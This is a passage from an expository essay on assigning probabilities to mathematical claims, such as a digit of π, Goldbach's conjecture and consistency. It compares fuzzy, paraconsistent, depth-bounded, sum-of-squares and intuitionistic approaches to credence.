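This defence is sound, but it makes fuzzy logic less suitable for uncertainty about mathematics. In the same symposium, deSilva and Attikiouzel imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place and nobody knows whether he survived. If "John Doe is alive" has degree ½, then so does "John Doe is both dead and alive", which nobody would accept. Dubois, Prade and Smets would say that fuzzy logic is the wrong tool here, because being alive, unlike being tall, is not a matter of degree. It is not absurd to call a man of 1.75 metres half tall and half not tall. D is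 much more like John Doe's survival than like a man's height.

Dubois, Prade and Smets recommend possibility theory, which is not fully truth-functional, for uncertainty about claims that are simply true or false. It gives each state of the world a degree of possibility, and a claim is as possible as the most possible state in which it is true. If nothing is known about John Doe, then "alive" and "dead" both have possibility 1, while "both dead and alive" has possibility 0. Possibility theory therefore handles the crash, but it does not handle D. If the digit is not a 7, D is false in every state that satisfies the axioms, so it has possibility 0 no matter how little anyone has calculated.

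Elkan's other example was weaker. Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. Elkan wanted the evidence for "red inside and green outside" to be stronger than 0.5, because the two reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that no probability function allows this, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts.

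Fuzzy logic was by then a commercial success, in products such as camcorders and the automatic transmission of the 1994 Honda Accord. Elkan attributed this success to the design of the controllers. They typically had fewer than a hundred rules, engineers tuned the numbers by trial, and no rule used another rule's conclusion as a premise. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's sharp distinction between controllers and systems that reason, but agrees that fuzzy logicians owe a positive argument for using their logic to model uncertainty. Proofs are long chains in which each conclusion serves as a premise for later ones, so a wrong rule for "and" would do far more damage in a proof than in a controller.

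### Do D, G and C have degrees of truth?

One can still combine degrees of truth with degrees of belief by keeping them on separate scales. This would help with D, G or C only if these sentences had intermediate degrees of truth, and in Łukasiewicz's logic they have none. Sentences of arithmetic are built from equations between numbers, using connectives and quantifiers. An equation between two particular numbers is true or false, so its degree is 1 or 0. The connectives in the table give only 0 or 1 when their inputs are 0 or 1. "Every number has property F" takes the greatest lower bound of the degrees of its instances, and "some number has property F" takes the least upper bound, so both have degree 0 or 1 if all the instances do. Greg Restall proved a corresponding result about axioms in 1992, namely that Peano arithmetic formulated in Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic is classical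 Peano arithmetic.

Vague claims about mathematics do have degrees of truth. Suppose people agree that "there are few exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture below 10^100" is true to degree 1 if there are no exceptions and 0.6 if there are a million. If a ticket pays an amount equal to the claim's degree of truth, someone with credence 0.9 in no exceptions and 0.1 in a million should pay 0.9·1 + 0.1·0.6 = 0.96 for it. The 0.6 comes from the meaning of "few", and the 0.9 and 0.1 come from ignorance about the primes.

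The mathematician Daniele Mundici worked out which prices are coherent for such tickets. As Hosni and Landes report, a book is coherent exactly when it extends to a state, a function s from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 with two properties:

- s(A) = 1 if A has degree 1 under every valuation;
- s(A strong-or B) = s(A) + s(B) if "A strong-and B" has degree 0 under every valuation.

Coherent prices have the second property because, when "A strong-and B" always has degree 0, the degrees of A and B never add up to more than 1. The degree of "A strong-or B" is then their sum, and an average of sums is the sum of the averages. States thus extend probability to vague events. On D, G and C a state is an ordinary probability function, so if the valuations respect the axioms of arithmetic, D again has price 0 or 1.

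Another combination leaves D true or false and gives the sentence "probably D" a degree of truth, defined as the probability of D. Łukasiewicz's connectives join sentences that begin with "probably", while classical logic governs what comes after the word. When A has probability ½, "probably A, and probably not A" has degree ½, but "probably (A and not A)" has degree 0, so the two sentences that F confused are now distinct. The logic can also express the addition rule. If A and B exclude each other, "probably (A or B)" has the same degree as "probably A" strong-or "probably B". The logic is a good language for writing down and checking reasoning about probabilities, but it doesn't determine which probability to assign to G, and classically equivalent claims must still have equal probabilities.

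### Pairs of numbers for claims with gaps

Kleene's logic also combines with probability, but each event then has two numbers instead of one. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (Negri, 2018) defines a partial event by two disjoint sets of outcomes, one in which the event happens and one in which it fails. The event is uncertain in all other outcomes. For example, an event defined on the roll of a fair die might happen on 2 or 4, fail on 5 and remain uncertain on 1, 3 or 6. Its partial probability is the pair (1/3, 1/6), which gives the probability that it happens and the probability that it fails.

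Negation swaps the two numbers. "The event or its negation" has the value (1/2, 0), because it happens on three of the six outcomes and is uncertain on the others. One claim counts as at least as probable as another only if its first number is at least as high and its second at least as low, so many pairs of claims can't be compared. Negri proves a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for bets on such events. Prices of 0.3 for a bet on A and 0.2 for a bet on not-A give A the value (0.3, 0.2), and the remaining 0.5 is the probability that A is neither true nor false.

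Negri allows this remainder to represent either a lack of knowledge or a real gap in the world. D has no such gap, and if the remainder represents ignorance, "D or not D" again falls short of certainty. Someone who thinks that an arithmetical claim is true only if a proof exists might hold that G could be neither true nor false. But Kleene's tables would then make even "if G then G" neither true nor false, although anyone can prove it.

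### Reasoners with conflicting sources

Mathematicians also have to deal with sources that disagree, as when one referee accepts a proof and another reports a counterexample. The logicians Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed a four-valued logic for a computer that receives information from such sources. The computer may have been told that a claim is true, that it is false, both, or neither. It labels a conjunction "told true" if both parts have that label, and "told false" if at least one part is labelled "told false". Negation swaps the two labels. Ciucci and Dubois explain that the result is Kleene's logic if no claim gets both labels, and Priest's logic of paradox if every claim gets at least one.

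In Belnap–Dunn logic a contradiction does not imply everything, so credence ½ in a false claim about π no longer commits anyone to credence ½ in winning $1 billion. This removes the absurdity in Bloom and Demski's bet on the digit. The logic helps less within arithmetic, because anyone who accepts 0 = 1 can still multiply both sides by n and conclude that every number equals 0.

Probabilities over this logic divide a total of 1 among four regions. Suppose a claim A has 0.6 for belief alone, 0.1 for disbelief alone, 0.1 for conflict and 0.2 for no information. Then P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.2. The contradiction "A and not A" has probability 0.1, and "A or not A" has probability 0.8. Dunn's version assumed that all events are independent, which would rule out the links between conjectures that matter most. Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad removed this assumption, so conditional probabilities make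 sense in their version.

Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, extend that work to a six-valued logic by adding the values "reliably true" and "reliably false". A new operator marks the information about a claim as reliable. Excluded middle holds for any claim with this mark, and a contradiction about such a claim again implies everything. They prove that the resulting probabilities have equivalent descriptions using one, three or six numbers per claim. They also give rules for revising these probabilities on evidence that makes a claim more or less likely without settling it, the kind mathematicians usually have about open conjectures.

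Their paradigm of a reliable claim is a mathematical conjecture. A person may have no idea whether it is true and still be sure that it is either true or false, but not both, and that a proof or refutation would settle it for good. Someone certain that D is reliable in this sense must have P(D) + P(not D) = 1 and P(D and not D) = 0. This rules out gaps and conflicts, the two extra dimensions, so ordinary probability applies to D. An intuitionist would agree that D is reliable, since a finite calculation settles it, but would not agree about G, since nobody has a method that is sure to prove or refute it. The same dispute arises over C because it is a claim about all proofs.

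*Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (Goertzel, 2021) uses four truth values in a design for an AI system. The system generates many variations on its own experience, for instance by leaving out random parts of its memory, and averages a claim's four-valued status over them to get a strength and a confidence for the claim. Connectives are truth-functional within each variation but not for the averages, as one would expect from Paris's theorem.

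This approach is still open to the objection in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* that "both" and "neither" describe someone's information rather than the claim. If no source has reported on D, Belnap and Dunn's tables give "D or not D" the value "neither", which repeats Kleene's mistake. The four values are a reasonable way to record what sources have said, but they don't work well for deriving what follows from those reports when the claim is mathematical.

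### Sentences about their own truth

Intermediate degrees appear once a language can express claims about the truth of its own sentences. The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent classical theory of arithmetic can have a predicate "true" for which it proves "'A' is true if and only if A" for every sentence A of its own language. The liar, a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, would produce a contradiction. In Łukasiewicz's logic the liar's degree t must satisfy t = 1 − t, so it is ½. Other self-referential sentences built with these connectives also have solutions, because the formulas in the table are continuous and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. Without continuity, a solution may not exist. For example, if the language could also express "A has degree exactly 1", the sentence "this sentence does not have degree exactly 1" would have no possible degree.

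In 2000 Petr Hájek, Jeff Paris and John Shepherdson showed that one can add such a truth predicate to Peano arithmetic in Łukasiewicz's logic without contradiction. But Restall had found that the resulting theory is ω-inconsistent, which means that for some property, it implies that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also that some number lacks it. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and cannot use infinitely many instances. Let μ be the sentence "for some n, n copies of μ joined by strong-and are not true".

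1. Suppose μ falls short of degree 1 by some amount s. Each further copy adds another s to the shortfall, so once n is at least 1/s, the joined sentence has degree 0.
2. Then it is fully true that some n makes the joined sentence untrue. This is μ, so μ has degree 1, which contradicts step 1.
3. So μ has degree 1, and any number of copies that one can actually write out, joined by strong-and, also has degree 1.
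4. But since μ has degree 1, some n makes the joined sentence untrue. This n cannot be 1, 2, 3 or any other ordinary number.

The theory is therefore false of the ordinary natural numbers and holds only in structures that also contain infinitely large ones. This is a serious drawback for a theory meant to describe arithmetic, although D, G and C do not involve truth and keep their degrees of 0 or 1.

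In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept classical logic and added a symbol P to the language for the reasoner's own credences. They proved that there is a coherent P such that whenever a < P(A) < b for fractions a and b, the reasoner has credence 1 in the sentence "a < P(A) < b". Such a reasoner knows its credences to any desired precision but never exactly.

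Let λ be the sentence "P(λ) < ½". If P(λ) were below ½, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of λ, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were above ½, the reasoner would be certain that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0. So P(λ) = ½. This is a credence, not a degree of truth like the ½ that Łukasiewicz's logic assigns to the liar. The sentence λ is false, since ½ is not less than ½, and "λ or not λ" has credence 1, whereas the corresponding disjunction for the liar has degree ½ in Łukasiewicz's logic.

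A similar problem returns in another form. Let κ be the sentence "P(κ) < 1". By the same reasoning P(κ) = 1, so the reasoner is certain that P(κ) is below 1. For each n, it is also certain that P(κ) is above 1 − 1/n. It therefore assigns credence 1 to "for some n, P(κ) is at most 1 − 1/n" and credence 0 to every instance. No algorithm can compute this P, because it is coherent over all of arithmetic. Logical inductors are computable, but they satisfy only an approximate version of the same self-knowledge property.

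## Three-valued information and limited depth of reasoning

A reasoner can be certain of everything that follows from what it accepts if "follows" covers only what it can work out with little computation. The logician Marcello D'Agostino and several colleagues have developed a hierarchy of such restricted notions of consequence, the depth-bounded Boolean logics. These logics keep the classical "and", "or" and "not" but limit how deeply a reasoner may nest suppositions.

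### Jack, Anne and George

*A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) introduces the idea with a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack looks at Anne, who looks at George. Jack is married and George is not. Does it follow that somebody married is looking at somebody unmarried? More than 80 per cent of experimental subjects get this wrong, mostly by answering that one cannot tell. It does follow, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her.

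The solution uses Anne's marital status, which nobody told the subjects. D'Agostino (2015), in *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, distinguishes actual information, which a reasoner holds and can use, from virtual information, which the reasoner only supposes temporarily. The textbook by D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues (2024), *Depth-bounded Reasoning. Volume 1*, compares the two to ways of filling in a sudoku, as Solares-Rojas (2025) explains in a review. A player uses ink when the clues leave only one candidate for a cell, and a pencil and eraser when the only way forward is to try a digit and see what follows.

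Each sentence has one of three values: "informed true" (1), "informed false" (0) or "not informed". The tables for compound sentences match Kleene's except where both parts have the value "not informed". D'Agostino takes this exception from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Someone who doesn't know whether an animal is a mouse, or whether it is a chipmunk, will still deny that it is both. The same person may have no opinion on "it is a mouse and it is in the kitchen". So when a reasoner is informed about neither A nor B, "A and B" may have the value 0 or "not informed", and "A or B" may have the value 1 or "not informed". The values of A and B do not determine which, and no finite set of ordinary truth tables gives the same logic.

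A sentence follows from some premises at depth 0 if it has the value 1 in every assignment that respects the tables and gives all the premises the value 1. A short list of inference rules defines the same relation. One rule lets us infer B from "A or B" and "not A", and none of the rules begins with a supposition. A sentence follows at depth k + 1 if, for some sentence S, it follows at depth k both from the premises together with S and from the premises together with "not S". Usually S must be part of a premise or of the conclusion.

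In the puzzle, let J, M and H stand for "Jack is married", "Anne is married" and "George is married". The question is whether the sentence Y, "(J and not M) or (M and not H)", follows from J and "not H".

1. At depth 0, the reasoner is not informed about M, so neither half of Y has a definite value. The table for "or" then permits "not informed" for Y, and Y does not follow.
2. At depth 1, the reasoner may split on M. If M is true, the second half of Y is true, and so is Y.
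3. If M is false, the first half is true, and again so is Y. Both cases end in Y, so Y follows at depth 1.

There are no logical truths at depth 0. "A or not A" becomes one at depth 1, and m nested splits are enough for any classical inference with m different letters. Deciding whether a conclusion follows at depth k takes time of order n^(k+2), where n is the total length of the premises and conclusion. Depths add up along a chain of reasoning, so a lemma of depth 2 and a further argument of depth 3 may together need depth 5. In *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*, D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas build similar hierarchies for Kleene's logic, the logic of paradox and Belnap–Dunn logic. Without a depth limit, inference in each of these logics is as hard as in classical logic.

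### Belief functions from case splits

D'Agostino, Flaminio and Hosni (2017), in *Rational Beliefs Real Agents Can Have*, suggested basing degrees of belief on these logics, so that realistic reasoners could meet the standard. Baldi and Hosni worked out a construction:

1. List the sentences to which the available information attaches a weight directly. The weights sum to 1. If there is no information, start from a single blank entry.
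2. Make each entry the root of a tree. At each new level, split at least one of the deepest leaves into "leaf and S" and "leaf and not S". The sentence S may differ from leaf to leaf.
3. Divide the weight of a split leaf between its two successors in any proportion.
4. The belief B_k(A) is the total weight of the leaves at level k from which A follows at depth 0. The plausibility Pl_k(A) is the total weight of the leaves from which "not A" does not follow at depth 0.

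The puzzle's only root is "J and not H", which has weight 1. Suppose the reasoner splits on M and assigns 0.6 to Anne being married.

| Sentence | B_0 | Pl_0 | B_1 | Pl_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is married | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anne is not married | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anne is married or not married | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody married looks at somebody unmarried | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two beliefs rise to 1 however the reasoner divides the weight, whereas the first two depend entirely on the division. These are belief functions, but over a weaker logic than Jaffray's. In Jaffray's logic, a ticket on "A or not A" always pays.

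Baldi and Hosni prove that every probability function on a propositional language is the limit of such beliefs. With n letters, the beliefs reach the limit at level n. If the reasoner splits on every letter in turn, the leaves are the 2^n rows of the truth table, and the weight of each row can be its probability. Given a row, reasoning at depth 0 settles every sentence, so B_n is the probability function itself.

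Conversely, a sequence of trees yields a probability in the limit if every sentence reaches some level at which all the leaves decide it, and no leaf contains a deep contradiction, meaning one that classical logic can derive but depth 0 cannot. Once all the leaves decide both A and B, and no leaf with positive weight supports both, the weight supporting "A or B" is the weight supporting A plus the weight supporting B, which is the addition rule that B_0 lacks.

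The trees can still be enormous. Baldi and Hosni therefore consider a version of a standard problem, deciding whether any probability function satisfies a given list of linear constraints. The standard problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a fast general algorithm. In their version, each inequality has beliefs on one side and plausibilities on the other. They obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for it when the depth k is fixed, every tree uses the same splits, and the reasoner splits only on parts of the sentences in the constraints, choosing splits that decide as many cases as possible.

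Polynomial time can still be impractically long here. If the constraints have s parts, there may be s^(2^k − 1) sets of splits to try at depth k. For s = 100, this is 10^14 at depth 3 and 10^62 at depth 5. Baldi and Hosni describe their algorithms as essentially brute force and hope for better ones.

### Sum-of-squares pseudo-expectations

Computer scientists also limit reasoning by the degree of the polynomials in a proof. The sum-of-squares method goes back to Naum Shor in the 1980s and to Pablo Parrilo and Jean Lasserre around 2000. Each claim becomes a variable x that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so x² = x. Premises become equations: "not both x and y", for instance, is xy = 0. For an even number d, a degree-d pseudo-expectation assigns a number Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most d, with these properties:

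- Ẽ is linear, and Ẽ[1] = 1;
- Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every q of degree at most d/2;
- Ẽ[r·p] = 0 whenever p = 0 is a premise and r·p has degree at most d.

One can read Ẽ[x] as a credence in the claim x. In the puzzle, let a be 1 if Anne is married and y be 1 if the answer is yes. The case where Anne is married gives a(1 − y) = 0, and the case where she is not gives (1 − a)(1 − y) = 0. Adding the two equations replaces the case split and gives 1 − y = 0, so Ẽ[y] = 1 at degree 2, whatever the credence Ẽ[a].

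Averages over a real probability distribution have all three properties at every degree, but a pseudo-expectation need not come from any distribution. Two claims disagree if one is true and the other false, so among three claims x, y and z, at most two of the three pairs can disagree. The algebra is simpler if true is 1 and false is −1, so that x² = y² = z² = 1 and the disagreement of x and y is (1 − xy)/2. Setting Ẽ[x], Ẽ[y] and Ẽ[z] to 0, and Ẽ[xy], Ẽ[yz] and Ẽ[xz] to −½, gives a valid degree-2 pseudo-expectation in which each disagreement has a credence of 0.75. A gambler can then sell the bookmaker tickets on all three disagreements for 2.25 and never pay out more than 2.

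Degree 4 rules this out, because

1 + xy + yz + xz = ¼(1 + xy + yz + xz)².

The identity follows from expanding the square and replacing x², y² and z² with 1. The right-hand side is a multiple of a square, so a degree-4 pseudo-expectation must give the left-hand side a value of at least 0. The credences in the three disagreements therefore add up to at most 2.

In general, for variables that take two values, either a degree-d pseudo-expectation exists or there is an identity that writes −1 as a sum of squares plus multiples of the premises, with no term above degree d. They cannot both exist, since applying Ẽ to the identity would give −1 on one side and at least 0 on the other. So if the premises admit no coherent credences at degree d, such an identity proves it. The identity has roughly n^d coefficients for n variables, though in some awkward systems the coefficients themselves are huge.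 For a fixed degree, semidefinite programming, an optimisation technique, normally finds either the pseudo-expectation or the identity in polynomial time, up to rounding error.

Premises can have a low-degree sum-of-squares refutation even when refuting them by cases takes many nested splits. Suppose n + 1 pigeons each sit in exactly one of n holes, and no two share a hole. For each hole, let e be 1 minus the number of pigeons in it. The premises make e either 0 or 1, so e = e². The e's for all the holes add up to n − (n + 1) = −1, so −1 is a sum of squares, and degree 2 refutes the premises for every n. A reasoner who splits only on whether a particular pigeon sits in a particular hole needs at least n − 1 nested splits. Sum-of-squares proofs are, however, poor at distinguishing odd from even numbers. An odd number of people cannot form two groups of equal size, but Dima Grigoriev proved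 in 2001 that refuting such a division requires a degree that grows in proportion to the number of people. Below that degree, a reasoner can coherently assign credence ½ to each person being in the first group.

### Long calculations and hidden contradictions

Neither measure captures why it is hard to decide D, the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. One can describe the calculation of the digit as a circuit, with a sentence for each gate that fixes its output in terms of its inputs. The circuit's inputs are known, so the rules of depth 0 give the output of the first gate, then the next, and so on up to the digit, without any suppositions. A reasoner who holds the whole description therefore has a belief of 0 or 1 in D at depth 0. Pseudo-expectations have the same problem. If Ẽ[x] = Ẽ[y] = 1 and a gate computes z = xy, then Ẽ[z] = 1 already at degree 2.

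Both methods are fast only relative to the length of the premises, and with known methods the premises for D would describe more than 10^100 steps. Logical omniscience returns because depth and degree limit an argument's complexity but not its length.

The reasoner could instead hold only the first million gates. D is then open, and a split on D allows a belief of 0.1. Some claims are still linked. For example, "the digit is odd" follows from D at depth 0, so it receives at least as much belief as D. But the construction also allows a belief of 0.9 in D.

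Depth suits searches better than calculations. To show by brute force that a hundred-digit number N is prime, a reasoner might split on each binary digit of the smaller factor, which takes about 166 nested splits. Before anyone has tested N, the estimate that it is prime with probability 1/ln N leaves a credence of about 229/230 for "N is the product of two smaller numbers". If N is prime, that sentence, written in terms of the factors' digits, is a deep contradiction. Baldi and Hosni exclude trees that give weight to deep contradictions, although this is the most important case for uncertainty about mathematics. They mention that including such trees would require moving the weight to the consistent leaves, which they leave out to keep the definitions simple.

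The redistribution of weight that Baldi and Hosni set aside also matters for learning from proofs. Suppose a reasoner splits on L, the weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture G, and then splits the L branch on G. When a proof of L appears, the leaf "not L" should lose its weight. Rescaling the other two leaves then raises belief in G by exactly as much as Bayes' theorem requires.

### Quantifiers

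This account is propositional, so it leaves G and C as unanalysed letters. D'Agostino, Costanza Larese and Sanjay Modgil add rules for quantifiers in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Assertion and Proof* (2021). They compare a domain to an urn of unknown individuals beside a box of known ones. Holding the information that everything has a property means being ready to agree that every individual in the box has it, and that one individual drawn from the urn has it. So at depth 0, once the premises have been tidied, each quantified variable in them may introduce at most one new individual.

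They illustrate the issue with coloured arrows between points. Wherever a red arrow joins two points, a path of two green arrows also joins them, and wherever a green arrow joins two points, so does a path of two blue arrows. If the point at the start of a blue arrow is coloured in, so is the point at its end. It follows that the same is true of red arrows. After tidying, the premises contain four variables, but the proof has to consider five points: the two ends of the red arrow, one point between them on the green path, and two more on the blue path. The inference therefore lies beyond depth 0.

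Whether a sentence follows at a given depth is decidable, though not necessarily quickly. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines the semantics and the hierarchy further. Both papers are about inference, and the weights would still have to be added.

With weights, the quantifier rules would restore some of the logical connections that a propositional language loses. "100 is the sum of two primes" is an instance of G, so it would receive at least as much belief as G. The rules would help less with C because, if Peano arithmetic is sound, its axioms don't decide C at any depth. A tree can then decide C only by splitting on it directly, and the weight can be chosen freely, much as in ordinary probability theory.

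A sum-of-squares system has finitely many variables, so it can express G only up to some bound. It can also express the claim that no proof of "0 = 1" in Peano arithmetic has fewer than a million symbols, using variables that encode a supposed proof. If a degree-d pseudo-expectation exists for this system, then reasoning of degree d cannot rule out such a proof. This result shows a limit of the method but does not provide a credence in C.

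### Choosing splits and weights

Someone has to choose the splits, and a bad choice can use up all the available depth without helping. In the puzzle, splitting on whether Jack is married achieves nothing. Baldi and Hosni reply that the choice is part of the standard of rationality: a reasoner limited to depth k should use splits that decide the sentence in as many leaves as possible. This makes the standard definite, but finding the best splits may mean trying all of them. D'Agostino's more practical procedure applies the rules of depth 0 until they yield nothing new, and only then splits on some part of the premises or conclusion that the branch does not yet contain. It always finds a proof if there is one, though not always at the smallest depth. The sum-of-squares method avoids the problem by searching all proofs of a given degree at once, so the user chooses only the degree and how to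 write the claims as polynomials.

I find the lack of any way to learn from patterns more damaging. In a tree, each instance of G that a computer has verified receives belief 1, but belief in G itself stays where the reasoner put it, because no finite number of verified instances decides G. Similarly, no rule connects the frequencies of the known digits of π with a belief of 0.1 in D. Baldi and Hosni let the reasoner judge how to divide weights. In their urn example, someone may divide a weight equally between two colours because of symmetry, but they note that other divisions are possible.

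Pseudo-calibration partly answers this objection for pseudo-expectations. Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced it in 2016 while studying cliques, sets of points in a network that are all joined to one another. Large cliques almost never occur in a random network, but a reasoner of low degree may be unable to rule one out. Pseudo-calibration chooses the reasoner's credences so that simple statistics have, on average, the values they would have if somebody had hidden a large clique in the network. These credences reflect patterns, as 1/ln N reflects the density of the primes. But the patterns come from a random model that the user supplies beforehand, and an individual conjecture like G doesn't come with such a model.

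## Probability without excluded middle

Depth-bounded logics limit how long a reasoner may search for a proof. Intuitionistic logic sets no such limit but has a stricter standard for assertion. Asserting "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, so someone who has neither a proof nor a refutation of A, and no method sure to find one, has no grounds for asserting "A or not A". Credences in A and not-A may then add up to less than 1, even though the addition rule still holds.

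### Proofs and stages of knowledge

Intuitionistic logic began with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematical objects exist only when someone can construct them. His student Arend Heyting set out the principles of reasoning that Brouwer would accept as a formal system in 1930, as *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) recounts. The standard explanation of the connectives states what counts as a proof of each kind of sentence:

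- a proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B;
- a proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of the two, and it shows which one;
- a proof of "if A then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B;
- a proof of "not A" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of 0 = 1.

By this standard, a famous classical argument fails to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let r be √2 raised to the power √2. If r is rational, then r is an example. If r is irrational, then r raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals 2. The argument relies on "r is rational or r is irrational" without showing which is true, so an intuitionist does not count it as a proof. An intuitionist would accept √2 raised to the power log₂ 9, which equals 3, as an example.

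A proof of not-not-A shows that nobody can refute A. Any proof of A gives a proof of not-not-A, but the converse does not hold in general.

In 1965 the logician Saul Kripke gave this logic a simple kind of model. A Kripke model is a branching collection of stages of knowledge. One can think of a stage as the list of theorems that mathematicians have proved by a certain time, and every later stage keeps all of them. A later stage is one that could follow, not one that must. Compound sentences obey these rules:

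- "A and B" holds at a stage if both parts hold there, and "A or B" holds if at least one part does;
- "if A then B" holds at a stage if B holds wherever A does, both there and at every later stage;
- "not A" holds at a stage if A holds neither there nor at any later stage.

Kripke proved that an inference is valid in intuitionistic logic exactly when, in every Kripke model, its conclusion holds at every stage where its premises hold.

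A Kripke model yields credences once its stages are given weights that add up to 1. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the stages at which it holds. Each weight can be read as the credence that inquiry will reach that stage and go no further. For example, a model might have three stages: "undecided", with weight 0.5, "proved", with weight 0.3, and "refuted", with weight 0.2. At "undecided" nobody has settled A, and either of the other two stages may follow.

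| Sentence | Stages at which it holds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| A | proved | 0.3 |
| not A | refuted | 0.2 |
| A or not A | proved, refuted | 0.5 |
| not-not-A | proved | 0.3 |
| not (A or not A) | none | 0 |
| if not-not-A then A | all three | 1 |

Not-A does not hold at "undecided", because A could still be proved. Not-not-A does not hold there either, because A could still be refuted. Credence in not-not-A is therefore 0.3, whereas a classical reasoner with credence 0.2 in not-A would have credence 0.8 in not-not-A. Credence in "A or not A" is only 0.5, but credence in its negation is 0, because "A or not A" cannot be refuted at any stage.

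A and not-not-A have the same credence here only because the model is so small. A larger model could include a stage "irrefutable" after "undecided", at which mathematicians know that A cannot be refuted but have not found a proof. Only "proved" can follow it. If 0.1 of the weight moves there from "undecided", credence in not-not-A rises to 0.4 while credence in A stays at 0.3. Credence in "if not-not-A then A" falls from 1 to 0.5, because "irrefutable" is a counterexample to it.

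A sentence that holds at one stage also holds at every later stage. In the three-stage model, the set of stages at which a sentence holds must therefore be one of five: the empty set, "proved" alone, "refuted" alone, those two together, or all three stages. So any sentence built from A alone must have credence 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

The five sets form a Heyting algebra, which does for intuitionistic logic what a Boolean algebra does for classical logic. A Heyting algebra is an ordered collection of truth values with a lowest and a highest value. For any two values a and b, "a and b" is the greatest value below both, and "a or b" is the least value above both. "If a then b" is the highest value c for which "c and a" is no higher than b. "Not a" means "if a then the lowest value". In a Boolean algebra "a or not a" is always the highest value, but in the example it leaves out "undecided".

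Heyting algebras can also model questions that people settle by a procedure. *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (Conradie, Frittella and colleagues, 2018) uses them for cases such as whether an agreement is a valid contract. A court's ruling is the final test of validity, and the court may declare itself incompetent to rule.

### Weatherson's axioms

Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, gave axioms for probability that leave the choice of logic open. They amount to the conditions that Paris derived from betting:

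1. P(A) = 0 if everything follows from A.
2. P(A) = 1 if A is a theorem of the logic.
3. If B follows from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

None of these axioms mentions negation. To recover the familiar rule P(not A) = 1 − P(A), put not-A for B in the fourth axiom:

P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A) + P(A and not A).

Everything follows from "A and not A" in both logics, so the last term is 0. In classical logic "A or not A" is a theorem, so the term before it is 1 and the rule follows. In intuitionistic logic "A or not A" is not in general a theorem, and all that remains is

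P(A) + P(not A) = P(A or not A) ≤ 1.

Textbooks often replace the third axiom with the weaker requirement that equivalent sentences have equal probability, and apply the fourth only to claims that exclude each other. In classical logic this makes no difference, but Weatherson shows that in intuitionistic logic the weaker axioms allow some absurd credences. Suppose p and q are unrelated claims, and someone gives credence 1 to every sentence that follows from "p or q" and 0 to every other sentence. This person is certain of "p or q" but gives credence 0 to both p and q. These credences satisfy the weaker version of the fourth axiom but violate the full one. The third axiom also rules out negative weights. If the stage "irrefutable" had weight −0.1, credence in not-not-A would be lower than credence in A, although not-not-A follows from A.

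*Paracomplete Probabilities* (2025) combines the same axioms with a logic that neither assumes excluded middle nor is intuitionistic.

Weatherson wrote mainly for people who had already given up ordinary probability. Many of them wanted to allow low credence in both a claim and its negation when there is little evidence either way. Glenn Shafer, who developed belief functions into a theory of evidence, would assign 0 to both when there is no evidence, which means giving up the addition rule. Weatherson thinks it makes more sense to keep that rule and stop requiring certainty about "A or not A", particularly for someone who ties belief to available evidence. Intuitionists can also answer the standard defences of classical probability more easily. These defences all assume classical logic, so an intuitionist can reject them all for that one reason, while someone who accepts classical logic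 must find a separate flaw in each.

### Bets that pay on discovery

In Weatherson's betting argument, a ticket on A pays $1 once people know that A is true, which may never happen. A ticket on "A or B" pays exactly when a ticket on A or a ticket on B would. The bettors are at some stage of a Kripke model and do not know whether they will ever reach a later one. They value a collection of tickets at the sum of their credences in the claims. Their credences are incoherent if they value one collection less than another even though it is sure to pay at least as much. Weatherson proved that credences are coherent exactly when they satisfy the four axioms for intuitionistic logic.

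1. Suppose someone's credences break the fourth axiom for A and B. Tickets on A and on B together always pay the same as tickets on "A or B" and on "A and B": $2 if people know both claims, $1 if they know only one, and nothing otherwise. But the bettor values the two pairs differently, so the credences are incoherent. Similar bets deal with the other axioms.
2. For the converse, suppose the credences satisfy the axioms. Given k claims, let cₙ be the sentence "at least n of these claims hold". For three claims, c₂ is "(A₁ and A₂) or (A₁ and A₃) or (A₂ and A₃)".
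3. Repeated use of the fourth axiom gives P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ) = P(c₁) + … + P(cₖ). For two claims, this is the fourth axiom itself.
4. The value of a collection is therefore the credence that it pays at least $1, plus the credence that it pays at least $2, and so on.
5. If one collection always pays at least as much as another, then "the second pays at least $n" implies "the first pays at least $n" for every n. By the third axiom each term for the first collection is at least as large, and so is the sum.

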